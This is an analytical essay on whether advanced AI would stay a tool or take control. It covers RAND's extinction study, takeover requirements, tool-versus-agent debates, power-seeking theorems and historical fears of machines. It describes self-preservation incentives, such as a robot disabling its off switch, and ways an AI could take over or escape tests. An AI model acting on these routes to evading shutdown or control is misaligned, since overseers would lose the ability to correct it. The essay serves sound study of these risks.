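Much of the knowledge that chip factories need is not in any textbook. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a certain machine from failing. Lee thinks that if they all vanished, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable system could work out the rest by trial and error. She suspects that robots are limited more by their software than by their hands. If so, the same progress that makes AI better at planning would also make robots better at physical work.

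Lee's record of slow rollouts is better evidence than anyone has for the fast view, but it comes from a period when people did all the engineering. Whether it still applies depends on how much machines can speed up factory work, where Thorstad's slow steps are hardest to avoid.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people to keep them running, and Lee agrees. Cotra would like someone to measure and track this number, because a takeover gets easier as it falls. An AI might be able to bribe, threaten or fool a few hundred people without anyone noticing, but not tens of millions.

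### Killing everyone and taking control

In 2025 three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could wipe out humanity if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and looked for counterexamples in nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate.

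The team found that humans would be hard to exterminate. It found no plausible way for AI to do it with nuclear weapons, because people are too numerous and too spread out. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's more guarded conclusions. The team could not rule out extinction by pandemic. It called extreme heating a true extinction threat and a possible counterexample to its hypothesis, though it could not say how AI would be instrumental in it.

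Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to carry on without human maintainers. AI Impacts has published a similar argument about the last requirement, self-sufficiency, saying that an AI that killed the people who run power grids and make chips would destroy what keeps it going. It might be able to learn their work, but its survival would depend on skills it had never tested.

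*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), published by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, objects that RAND examined human extinction, which would be harder for machines to achieve than takeover. When German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered, so about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants was enough. Whoever has control can decide later what to do with the population.

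The example shows that conquerors need not kill most of the people they conquer, but the ratio is misleading because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in the country and could have bombed other cities the next day. A machine would need an equally believable threat, or a way to take control without threats. The occupation ended after five years because stronger states outside the Netherlands were still fighting. If machines took over the whole world, there would be nobody outside to fight them.

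If the machines keep people alive to work for them, RAND's fourth requirement no longer applies. The Spanish ruled Mexico for three centuries and lived largely on what Mexicans grew. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take and keep control while people still did essential physical jobs. Those people could threaten to strike, but the machines could watch them and reward anyone who kept working.

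## Theory: whether a highly capable AI system would remain a tool

A system with enough copies, chips and robots to take over the world would still be harmless if it did only what people directed. Trost, in George Eliot's dialogue, assumed machines would always work this way. People now debate the question as a choice between tool AI and agent AI, a distinction that a 2012 blog post popularized.

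### Google Maps as a model

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised a research group that expected advanced AI to be dangerous by default. Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained, among other things, that the group had neglected the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* sets out this complaint separately.

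An agent and a tool both start by calculating which action would best achieve a goal, given some data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool only displays it, along with the alternatives and their likely effects. Google Maps, for example, plans a route better than Karnofsky could and shows it on a screen, but takes no action to get anybody to the destination. People stay in charge of a tool because a person decides whether to act on its results. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the research group, thought Karnofsky was wrong about this but admitted that the group had never clearly explained why in writing.

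*Tools want to become agents* gives one explanation. Suppose a mayor asks a tool for the best plan to reduce traffic jams with the money, staff and equipment the city has. The most capable piece of equipment is the tool itself, which could adjust every traffic light each second, as no official can. The best plan may well be to connect it to the lights and leave it running. If the mayor follows this advice, the tool becomes an agent, even though it advised honestly and had no wish for power.

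The mayor can refuse and put up with more traffic. Karnofsky's safeguard therefore works as long as people are willing to accept worse results to keep it. They also have to understand the plans they approve, which gets harder as the plans get cleverer. Wiener saw the same difficulty with the intelligent slave, whose master cannot choose all his steps and still make full use of him.

### Many services instead of one mind

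Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned the assumption that a superintelligent system would be a single mind-like entity. He imagined a large collection of AI services instead. One translates, another designs circuits, another checks the designs, and others develop new services on request. Together they could do whatever a superintelligent mind could do. In EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), a talk on the same idea, Drexler said that agents would be useful products of this technology but need not be central to it.

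People stay in charge here because each service has a limited task, a limited budget and a defined end. A service that designs a bridge is finished once it delivers the drawings. People decide which services to combine, and they can use one service to check another's work.

Limiting each part of a system does not always limit the whole. The taxi owner's earning system could consist of separate services that forecast demand, set fares and dispatch cars, each of which runs for a second and stops. Connected in a loop, they would still stop serving the unprofitable suburb without asking anyone. Drexler could fairly reply that somebody had to build the loop and that anyone can inspect it, unlike the inside of a language model.

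Less careful builders have access to the same parts. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that whoever has trustworthy tools can probably use the same methods to make an untrustworthy agent. Drexler hardly disagrees, since the post quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". His proposal shows how people could get the benefits of superintelligence without a superintelligent agent, but not that everyone would choose to do so.

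### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), base their argument less on the machine's design than on the institutions around it. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. Their central distinction, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, is between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is how much it can change in the world. Engineers increase a system's capability, but people must grant it power, and they may not do so until decades after the technology first works if mistakes would be dangerous.

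The essay lists ways to control a capable system, including audits, fail-safes that stop it when something goes wrong, and the rule of least privilege, under which a program gets access only to what its task requires. Unlike Karnofsky's proposal, these methods don't require a person to approve every step. For example, a bank can set a low cap on the sums a system moves by itself and check the records each night. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's jobs to increasingly involve controlling AI.

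They also respond to Wiener's bottle factory example, arguing that a system usually has to do well at something less important before a company lets it run anything important, and that one that took its orders absurdly literally would fail at that earlier stage. That seems right about systems that are merely stupid. But a capable system might pass the early tests and behave differently once it controlled more, either because its new situation was unlike the old ones or because it could tell a test from actual use.

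*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects would not show that AI is like past technologies. Effects that are gradual at first can still lead to an outcome without precedent. Slow adoption gives people time to set limits, but they may not use that time.

According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan himself seemed to foresee in an interview that chief executives could hand most or all big company decisions to AI systems. That future strains the distinction between capability and power. An executive could still reject the advice, as the mayor could, but if following it nearly always produces better results, the system has power in every sense except the legal one.

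In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion to their essay. They found it strange that interest in the essay had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, because one product is poor evidence about the course of AI. By the same reasoning, an impressive product would not refute their theory, so it will take a long time to test.

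### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that people who fear a takeover are projecting human psychology onto machines. In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals and that intelligence alone does not produce it. Pinker makes a similar argument. On this view, people stay in charge because they write the machine's objectives and don't need to include a desire for power.

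The thesis of instrumental convergence is an answer to LeCun because it attributes no such lust to machines. It holds that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Steve Omohundro argued for the thesis in 2008, and Nick Bostrom later gave it its usual form, which Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources.

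The standard example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, and nothing else can go wrong. If it disables its off switch first, its chance of success rises from 95% to 100%. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch, even though it doesn't fear death.

LeCun replied to this example in a public debate in 2019. He said that the robot has no more reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers would have to be very stupid to leave safeguards out of a powerful machine's objectives. One such safeguard might be a penalty for touching the switch. If the penalty is greater than 5% of the coffee's value, the robot leaves the switch alone.

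But the designers have to penalise the right things. The robot might lock the kitchen door instead, or persuade its owner to go out for the afternoon. LeCun would presumably answer, as Pinker does, that engineers find and fix such problems. That again depends on the early failures being small enough to survive.

Gallow points out a gap in Bostrom's thesis, which moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will probably pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. A machine that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop on the way to develop advanced technology.

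### Three outcomes out of four

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to test whether the worry has any basis besides anthropomorphism. In a small example that shows the core of their result, a machine has two possible actions. One switches it off for good, and the other keeps it on and lets it choose between three further outcomes, A, B and C. The machine always chooses the outcome it values most.

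There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to rank the four outcomes. Being off comes first in 6 of them, and A, B or C comes first in the other 18. If we know nothing about what the machine values and treat every ranking as equally likely, the chance that staying on is best is

18 ÷ 24 = 3/4.

If a machine that stayed on could choose among 99 outcomes, the chance that staying on was its better choice would be 99%. The calculation does not assume that the machine wants to survive. Staying on is usually the better choice because most of the things the machine might want are available only if it stays on.

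Turner and colleagues prove a more general version. Their result starts with any assignment of values to outcomes and considers every way of swapping those values among the outcomes. If one action offers everything that another offers, apart from the labels on the outcomes, plus something extra, then under certain conditions the first action is better in at least as many of the swapped versions as the second. They similarly define power as how well an agent can expect to do, averaged over the goals it might have. If each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1, a machine that is off averages 1/2, and one that can settle in the better of two outcomes averages 2/3.

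The result applies to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends on one fixed screen, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of situations. Most ways of scoring the game therefore favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like the real scoring.

The effect depends on how far ahead the machine plans. Suppose staying on leads first into a corridor, with A, B and C beyond it, and the machine considers only what happens next. It then compares being off with being in the corridor, and is equally likely to choose either. Drexler's short, bounded tasks should therefore weaken the incentive to stay on, and the long projects that companies want to give to AI agents should strengthen it.

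The first paper's theorems concern perfect decision-makers in a small world where nothing is hidden. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the result to many imperfect decision-makers, provided that changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect what the system does. On his website, TurnTrout, Turner calls the first paper's focus on perfect decision-makers misleading. He also now thinks the paper was wrong to treat reward as what a trained agent is trying to get. Reward changes a system during training, and the resulting system may pursue something else.

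Avoiding shutdown also falls far short of taking over. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that capable agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet understand when seeking power, in their sense, disempowers anyone else.

### Which goals a system is likely to have

The figure of three in four depends on every ranking being equally likely. Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a machine's desires are random, and still finds that less follows than Bostrom thought. Such a machine would favour options that lead to more choices later, but Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that this is different from favouring survival.

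The machine can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round that has a one in six chance of killing it. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With at most three rounds, it has four plans: take the safe option at once, take it after one round, take it after two, or play all three. Three of the four plans start with a round that could kill it. If each plan is equally likely to suit the machine best, the odds are three to one that it does best by risking death, and the same reasoning earlier gave three-to-one odds in favour of staying on.

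Gallow finds two other biases in machines with random desires. One is towards plans that leave less to chance. It may count against seizing power, since whether a takeover succeeds depends on how people react. In a comment on a draft, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

The other bias is towards keeping one's present desires, which he thinks is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this, arguing that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. For example, someone who no longer wants to be a pianist makes no mistake in selling the piano. It is less clear that the argument applies to a machine that still has its original goal and can foresee losing it.

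The argument's weakest assumption is that a system's desires are random. Gallow mentions that a system trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it might want, but he sets the point aside. Thorstad (2026) develops it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her, and most ways of shuffling his values among these options would make him a criminal. It doesn't follow that he narrowly escaped a life of crime, because his upbringing didn't shuffle his values at random, and training doesn't shuffle a machine's values at random either.

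Thorstad also shows how odd the counting method is. He replaces the single "off" outcome with a place called Dreamland, where the machine does something harmless forever, and supposes that it can count sheep there in nine different ways. Nine of the twelve outcomes are now in Dreamland, so the method gives three-to-one odds that the machine will go and count sheep. If that were right, people could make dangerous machines harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Surely a sensible machine would instead treat the nine outcomes as more or less the same, in which case the number of outcomes is weak evidence of what a machine will do.

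Training is less reassuring than Thorstad suggests, however. Companies train systems to finish tasks, and a system that preferred being off to everything else would be useless to them. If training made "off" the favourite in one case in a hundred instead of one in four, staying on would be best in the other 99. Companies can also reward systems for stopping when someone tells them to. A system could in principle learn both, just as an employee can like her work and still go home when the office closes. Experiments are needed to find out whether training achieves this.

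Thorstad offers a little evidence of his own. He asked GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. The answer was no, with good moral reasons. So a language model understands an instruction far better than the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" did. But a model that understands what people want may still not do it, particularly during a long task that nobody is monitoring.

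His best point is that power-seeking comes in degrees. Nearly everyone wants money, but few people would rob a bank, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. An argument that machines would take over has to show that they would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and none of the theorems shows this.

Still, most people have no chance of ruling the world, so their restraint is a weak test. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that instrumental convergence may predict little in general, because we often cannot say which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For example, a sailor gains more power from a boat than from a greenhouse, while the reverse is true for a gardener. But he concludes that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that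 could have everything would not need to choose between the two.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a September reply to Gallow, tries to avoid the question of which goals a system is likely to have. It treats people's ability to override a system as a disadvantage to the system whatever its goal, which gives the system some incentive to reduce that ability. The paper concedes that this establishes the direction of the incentive but not its size, and so does not predict behaviour. A system whose goal is to do what its operators currently want also looks like an exception, because an override would not hinder it but would help it learn what they want.

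*Institutional AI* (2026) is less careful. It states that convergent goals appear in advanced systems whatever their final objectives, which is a stronger claim than these theorems prove.

### Why people build agents anyway

Even if tools are safer, companies may prefer agents. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be both more intelligent and more useful. For example, if a task takes 1,000 steps and a person spends thirty seconds approving each one, the approvals take more than eight hours. A competitor that skips them saves that time, and the company that insists on them is in the position of Butler's mill owner.

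Gwern's second claim is that a system that acts can learn better because it can choose what to try next. Language models complicate this claim because they gain much of their ability by predicting existing text, without acting in the world. A passive learner can therefore become quite capable. But a short program can turn such a model into an agent by repeatedly prompting it for the next step, carrying out that step and returning the result.

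Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think agency will emerge whether or not anyone wants it. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the book's online supplement, they argue that wanting a docile AI is not enough, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. This is plausible up to a point, since training on hard problems rewards a system for trying another way when the first one fails. A system with that habit might also look for a way around a rule, or around a person trying to stop it.

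But a system can pursue a goal persistently and still be obedient. A satnav calculates a new route to the same destination every time the driver takes a wrong turn, but it does nothing to force him to follow the route, and it stops when he cancels the trip. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires trained systems to keep their goals even when people try to change them. They support this partly with cases in which a model found its own way out of a test environment.

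They add that companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because customers want this, an argument that doesn't depend on any theory of training.

### Systems that only answer questions

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, takes the danger from agents seriously. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes as an alternative a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing any goal in the world.

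Bengio and his colleagues propose several ways to keep a highly capable system a tool. One is to fix the training objective so that it does not depend on interaction with the real world, so the system cannot score better by changing what people do. Another is to ask only counterfactual questions. If someone asks whether a bank will fail, a system could make its answer correct by saying yes and starting a run on the bank. If the question is whether the bank would fail supposing that nobody ever saw the answer, the system gains nothing by starting a run.

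A Scientist AI could help human researchers and help people work out how to build still more intelligent systems safely. It could also act as a guardrail, by estimating how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. Of these uses, the guardrail best answers Gwern, since a company could keep its profitable agents and add a check that is faster than human review. But the world would then contain powerful agents again, and its safety would depend on how good the check was and whether every company used it.

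The design also doesn't stop a user from building an agent around the Scientist AI. He could ask it which action is most likely to make him rich, take that action and ask again, or write a program to do this for him. The Scientist AI would still have no goals of its own. Whoever ran it would have to control access to it, which is a task for the kind of institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

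### When every machine stays a tool

Even if every machine remained a tool, people might still lose control through the gradual displacement that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which does not depend on any single transformative advance.

In a hypothetical company, software recommends suppliers, prices and new employees, and a person approves each recommendation. No program does anything until someone asks, so all of them are tools. Managers who overrule the software usually lose money, and they eventually stop doing it. Their successors never learn to judge the recommendations. Twenty years later a person still approves every recommendation, but nobody in the company could run it any other way, and its competitors are in the same position. This is roughly the world of Narayanan's chief executives a generation later.

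An objector could say that the machines have still not taken over. Every car in a traffic jam goes where its driver steers it, and nobody wanted the jam, but we don't say that the cars are in control. This is a reasonable complaint about the word "takeover". But drivers can complain to a government that needs their taxes and votes, and the government can build a railway. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this kind of pressure.

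Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled for a decade, or governments halted it, managers might have time to relearn their jobs. But the company in the example doesn't need better software than it already has, so once its managers have lost their skills, a halt in progress leaves them just as dependent on that software.

Non-agentic design would not protect against this either, since a Scientist AI could supply the recommendations as well as an agent could. Kulveit and colleagues call instead for international coordination, comprehensive regulation and new research on how to keep human influence strong. They disclose using Claude and ChatGPT to help write and edit their paper.

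## The historical record and surveys: how earlier machines were perceived

The simplest version of the vehicle objection is that people feared earlier machines too, and those machines remained tools. The railway, the motor car and the computer are fair tests of this because each changed daily life enormously and alarmed people who wrote down why.

### The railway

Henry David Thoreau lived for two years in a cabin within earshot of the Fitchburg Railroad. In *Walden* (1854) he wrote, "We do not ride on the railroad; it rides upon us." He was complaining about what some people do to others. In the surrounding lines, he says the sleepers under the rails are Irishmen and Yankees, meaning the labourers who wore themselves out laying track so that others could travel in comfort. Without those lines, the quotation sounds like the warning Butler gave nine years later.

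Elsewhere in the book he comes closer to the idea of control by a machine when he writes that farmers set their clocks by the train's whistle, so that one well-run institution "regulates a whole country". In November 1883 the American railway companies replaced dozens of local times with a few standard zones, and most towns changed their clocks to match, although Congress did not make the zones law until 1918. Railway managers chose the zones, and a town could refuse them, as Detroit did for years.

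Outside satires like Butler's, it is hard to find anyone in the period who expected locomotives to rule. Most recorded fears were more practical. In 1825 the *Quarterly Review* said that people would as soon let themselves be fired off on a rocket as trust themselves to a locomotive going twice as fast as a stagecoach. Landowners worried about their land and canal companies about their trade. Wordsworth wrote a sonnet in 1844 against a line into the Lake District. In the 1860s the surgeon John Erichsen described patients who fell ill after railway collisions without any visible injury. Some of these fears were reasonable, since a locomotive killed the politician William Huskisson on the day the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830.

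Several of the best-known railway fears seem to have no contemporary source. According to popular histories, a Bavarian medical board warned in the 1830s that the speed of trains would cause delirium, but nobody has found the document. The science writer Dionysius Lardner supposedly said that passengers on fast trains would suffocate, but nobody seems to have traced the remark to anything he wrote. The story that Victorians expected high speed to dislodge women's wombs also circulates without a reference. Such anecdotes make people in the past look sillier than they were, which makes it easier to dismiss people who are worried now.

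The best case for the view that railways controlled people comes from 1 August 1914. The Kaiser wrongly believed that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the movement of millions of men, because his staff had needed a year to plan the trains for an attack in the west. The misunderstanding came to light that night, and the trains went west. In 1925 the general who had run the army's railway section published a book arguing that he could have sent much of the army east in time.

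If he was right, the timetable bound the Kaiser only because Moltke thought it did. Either way, a machine without a will had become part of a plan that the machine's owners believed they could not cancel. Butler's comparison of a train to a foot that five hundred people share does not account for owners who are afraid to stop the train.

### The motor car and the horse

People who feared the early motor car mostly feared its drivers. Woodrow Wilson, then president of Princeton University, said in 1906 that nothing had done more than the car to spread socialist feeling in America, because it displayed the arrogance of the rich. Farmers complained that cars frightened their horses. Hardly anybody foresaw that cars would kill over 30,000 people a year in the United States by 1930 and about 1.2 million a year worldwide today. The car is therefore a poor example of a feared machine that turned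 out to be harmless, although the harm did not involve cars taking control of people.

Cars, trucks and tractors displaced horses and mules from their work. The US Department of Agriculture counted about 26 million horses and mules on American farms in 1915, 19 million in 1930, 14 million in 1940, 8 million in 1950 and 3 million in 1960, when it stopped the yearly count. The change came sooner in towns. Census takers counted about 3.2 million horses off farms in 1910 and about 1.7 million in 1920.

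Steam railways created more work for horses, which hauled goods and passengers to and from the stations. A forecaster in 1900 could have noted that the number of horses had kept growing alongside steam engines for most of a century, and that earlier worries about their future had come to nothing. If he had predicted that the growth would continue, he would have been wrong within twenty years.

The economist Wassily Leontief argued in 1983 that machines might replace human workers as they had replaced horses. To the usual reassurance that displaced workers find other jobs, if necessary at lower pay, he replied that cutting the oats ration would have let farmers keep their horses only a little longer. If a horse costs $100 a year to keep and a tractor does the same work for $60, the farmer could halve the oats. But a horse needs a certain amount of food to live, and once its work is worth less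 than that food costs, he would not want to keep it on any ration. Human wages face a similar limit, because workers also have to eat.

Most economists would object, correctly, that people are much more versatile than horses. When tractors took over ploughing, the ploughman could learn to repair them. People also own property, buy what other people make, and vote. The average American worker was far better off in 1960 than in 1915. But versatility protects people only while there is some work that machines do worse or at greater cost, and the argument from automata is about machines for which that might no longer be true.

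The replacement of horses by tractors also shows that a machine can displace others without having a will of its own. Farmers chose the tractor for good reasons, including that feeding horses and mules had taken up roughly a quarter of American cropland. Butler had expected people to live as comfortably under machines as horses did under people, but horses lost that comfort once their owners found a cheaper engine. Owners bred fewer foals and sent many of the old animals to slaughter.

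Horses had no control over the world to lose when tractors replaced them. People held that control both before and after. Anyone who uses the comparison to predict a takeover has to add that people who lose their work will also lose their influence, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. Unlike horses, people could use that influence while they still have it.

### "Giant brains"

The computer is the closest of the three cases to AI, and newspapers did write about it as a machine that thinks. In February 1946 the University of Pennsylvania and the US Army showed reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic calculator they had built in secret during the war. Martin (1995) describes the demonstration in *ENIAC*. The machine added 5,000 numbers in a second, then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that would take 30 seconds to reach its target. People with desk calculators needed three days for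 the same calculation. About a hundred of them, mostly women with college degrees, had been working out the army's firing tables under the job title "computer", a job that no longer exists.

Martin analysed the headlines of 43 newspaper articles about ENIAC. Reporters called it a magic brain, a wizard, a mathematical Frankenstein and a man-made robot brain. Photographs showed people looking small in a huge room of switches and wires, apparently tending the machine. A few writers objected, including Douglas Hartree, who had tested ENIAC himself. He complained to the London *Times* after it used the words "An Electronic Brain" in November 1946, and the paper printed his letter under a heading that called the term misleading and the machine "No Substitute for Thought". British and American papers kept using the term.

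A few months before the public came to see ENIAC as a wizard, the army gave the machine its first job, a calculation to check a proposed design for the hydrogen bomb. The calculation revealed several flaws in the design. It was the most dangerous work ENIAC ever did, and the machine ran it entirely on instruction.

Martin concludes that the headlines shaped public opinion for decades. They may have, but headlines are evidence only of what editors printed. The articles also aren't a random sample of the press, because they came from documents in a lawsuit over who invented the computer.

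Popular writing continued to describe computers as brains. Ensmenger's *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry* (2010) lists Edmund Berkeley's book *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* (1949), *Time*'s 1950 cover story "Can Man Build a Superman?", and, from a few years later, "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?" in *Collier's*. *Fortune* expected "office robots" to eliminate the human element. In the same magazine in 1964, Burck identified three fears about computers: that they would cause mass unemployment, that they would become so intelligent that they left most people in a humiliating position, and that their neat, clean answers would tempt people to stop making important decisions themselves.

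Burck took the last fear from an article in *Science* by David L. Johnson and Arthur L. Kobler, who thought that people were already keen to escape responsibility and that computers made escaping it easier. Sixty years earlier, this was roughly the same worry as the one about managers who approve every recommendation. Burck answered that business "does not operate in a monopolistic vacuum", and that a company which surrendered its judgment to a machine would lose to smarter competitors. His answer was reassuring in 1964, when the machine's judgment was usually worse. Once the machine's judgment is better, competition pushes companies to rely on it, much as competition pushed Butler's mill owner.

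### Why the makers said that computers only do as they are told

Computer makers had sometimes tried to impress people rather than calm them. When IBM presented its Mark I calculator in 1944, its president, Thomas J. Watson, insisted on a stainless steel case with blinking lights to make it look futuristic, according to Martin. Awe was good publicity when IBM was showing a single machine to the press, but it was less useful when the company had to rent machines to offices whose workers might lose their jobs to them.

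In *Chromium Plated Tabulator*, the historian Thomas Haigh dates the change to 1953, when commercial machines arrived and their makers began a concerted effort to "educate" managers about them. Ensmenger describes how IBM tried, from the early 1950s, to assure the public that computers were not about to "take over the world's affairs from the human inhabitants".

The company also helped pay for *Desk Set* (1957), a romantic comedy in which Spencer Tracy plays an efficiency expert who installs a computer in a television network's reference library, and Katharine Hepburn plays the librarian who expects to lose her job. The computer sends dismissal notices to the whole department, the head of the network and Tracy's character, who isn't on the payroll. It breaks down when somebody confuses "Corfu" with "Curfew", and is repaired with a hairpin. According to Ensmenger, the message was that computers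 were "useful but dimwitted servants, and unlikely masters".

Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* reports that the historian Charles Yood searched IBM's archives and found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases about fear of computers. He says the industry had to launch a full-scale publicity campaign, including testimony to Congress, against the idea that the electronic brain destroyed jobs. *Man Vs. Machine* (2014) quotes Watson's son, who by then ran IBM, as saying in April 1960 that only human beings could think creatively in the fullest sense. Freethink reproduces a newspaper page from the same year that reports, under a large headline, that IBM's experts see no threat to man's world from electronic brains. Samuel, who worked for IBM, published his refutation of Wiener that September.

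The campaign and its commercial purpose are well documented, but it is less clear how much business IBM lost because of the fear. IT Jungle (2014) says that orders for the company's 701 computer dried up after an IBM researcher came back full of predictions from the 1956 conference that launched the field of artificial intelligence. The story gives no source, and its dates don't fit. Time's *The Brain Builders* reported in 1955, a year before the conference, that IBM had already delivered 19 of the 701 and was taking orders for a newer model. The prediction in the story, that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, is one that Herbert Simon published in 1965. Yood thinks the image of the giant brain was perhaps the biggest reason for the slow progress of computers in business, but he also blames crude technology and senior executives who would not hand over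 their data.

The same article in Time describes IBM's idea of putting "electric energy in the place of brain power". This made IBM's position awkward, because the phrase suggests that the machine thinks, which it cannot do.

IBM had a commercial motive for saying that a computer "only does what it is told", but the claim was close to true of nearly all the computers it rented out in 1960, which did payroll and similar work by following steps that a programmer had written down. Samuel's own checkers program was already an exception. Still, IBM would have made the same claim whether or not it was true of later machines, so the claim is no evidence about them.

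The company was also largely right about jobs in the short run. Penn State cites a 1961 Bureau of Labor Statistics study of 20 companies that had installed a large computer. Of the 2,800 employees affected, nine were laid off. Yood adds that this figure understates the effect on jobs, because some companies moved people to other departments and waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant. Ensmenger notes that most of the resistance came from managers, who saw the computer as a source of power inside the company and did not want somebody else to have it. These managers feared losing power to the data-processing department.

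### What the public believed

Newspapers and publicity campaigns are indirect evidence of what people thought. In 1963 interviewers asked about 3,000 American adults directly about computers, and the psychologist Robert S. Lee published the results in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970. The interviewers read out statements, such as that these machines might one day be running our lives, and asked people whether they agreed. Lee then analyzed which answers tended to occur together.

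Lee found two groups of beliefs. In one, the computer was a "beneficial tool of man", useful in science, industry and space travel. In the other, it was an "awesome thinking machine" that thinks as people do and makes them feel inferior. The two were independent, so people who held the first view were about as likely as anyone else to hold the second.

The same person can see a machine as both a tool and a threat. An American in 1963 could think that computers were splendid for getting to the moon and also that they might end up in charge. So a poll in which most people call AI useful would not show that they have stopped fearing it. Attitudes can also change while the machines remain under human control. Australians surveyed about a decade after Lee's article were worried about losing their jobs to computers and about how much control computers could have over their lives.

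In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans to give, in their own words, the best metaphor for how AI works. They recruited the participants between May 2023 and August 2024 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They discarded answers that looked as though a chatbot had written them. A program sorted the remaining 11,790 by meaning, and the researchers merged the results into twenty groups.

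People most often compared AI to a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, or to a brain, with about 10% choosing each. The next most common comparisons were to a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). About 4% chose a genie or something similar, 4% a child, 1% a god and 0.5% a thief. Vehicles had no separate category, but one person compared AI to a car engine, which was counted as a tool.

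One common answer was an assistant, which one participant described as something you can delegate tasks to, though it makes mistakes. An assistant in this sense is an agent, though most people imagine it as perfectly loyal. Over the period, people became more likely to pick an assistant, a teacher or a friend and less likely to pick a computer or a search engine. The share of metaphors that Cheng and colleagues classed as human-like rose by 34%.

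The survey doesn't measure how many people fear AI, because participants were asked how AI works, and someone terrified of it can still answer "like a calculator". The sample matched the American population in age, sex, education and ethnicity, but people who do paid studies online are probably more at ease with computers than most. The researchers also scored each metaphor's warmth by how close its wording was to lists of warm and cold words, and both "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" came out as warm. Their finding that AI seemed 41% warmer by the end may therefore reflect a change in vocabulary more than a change in affection.

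### What experts believed

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed people who build or study AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Of those who answered, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, and 35% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off if they behave badly. About half (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Although 43% thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

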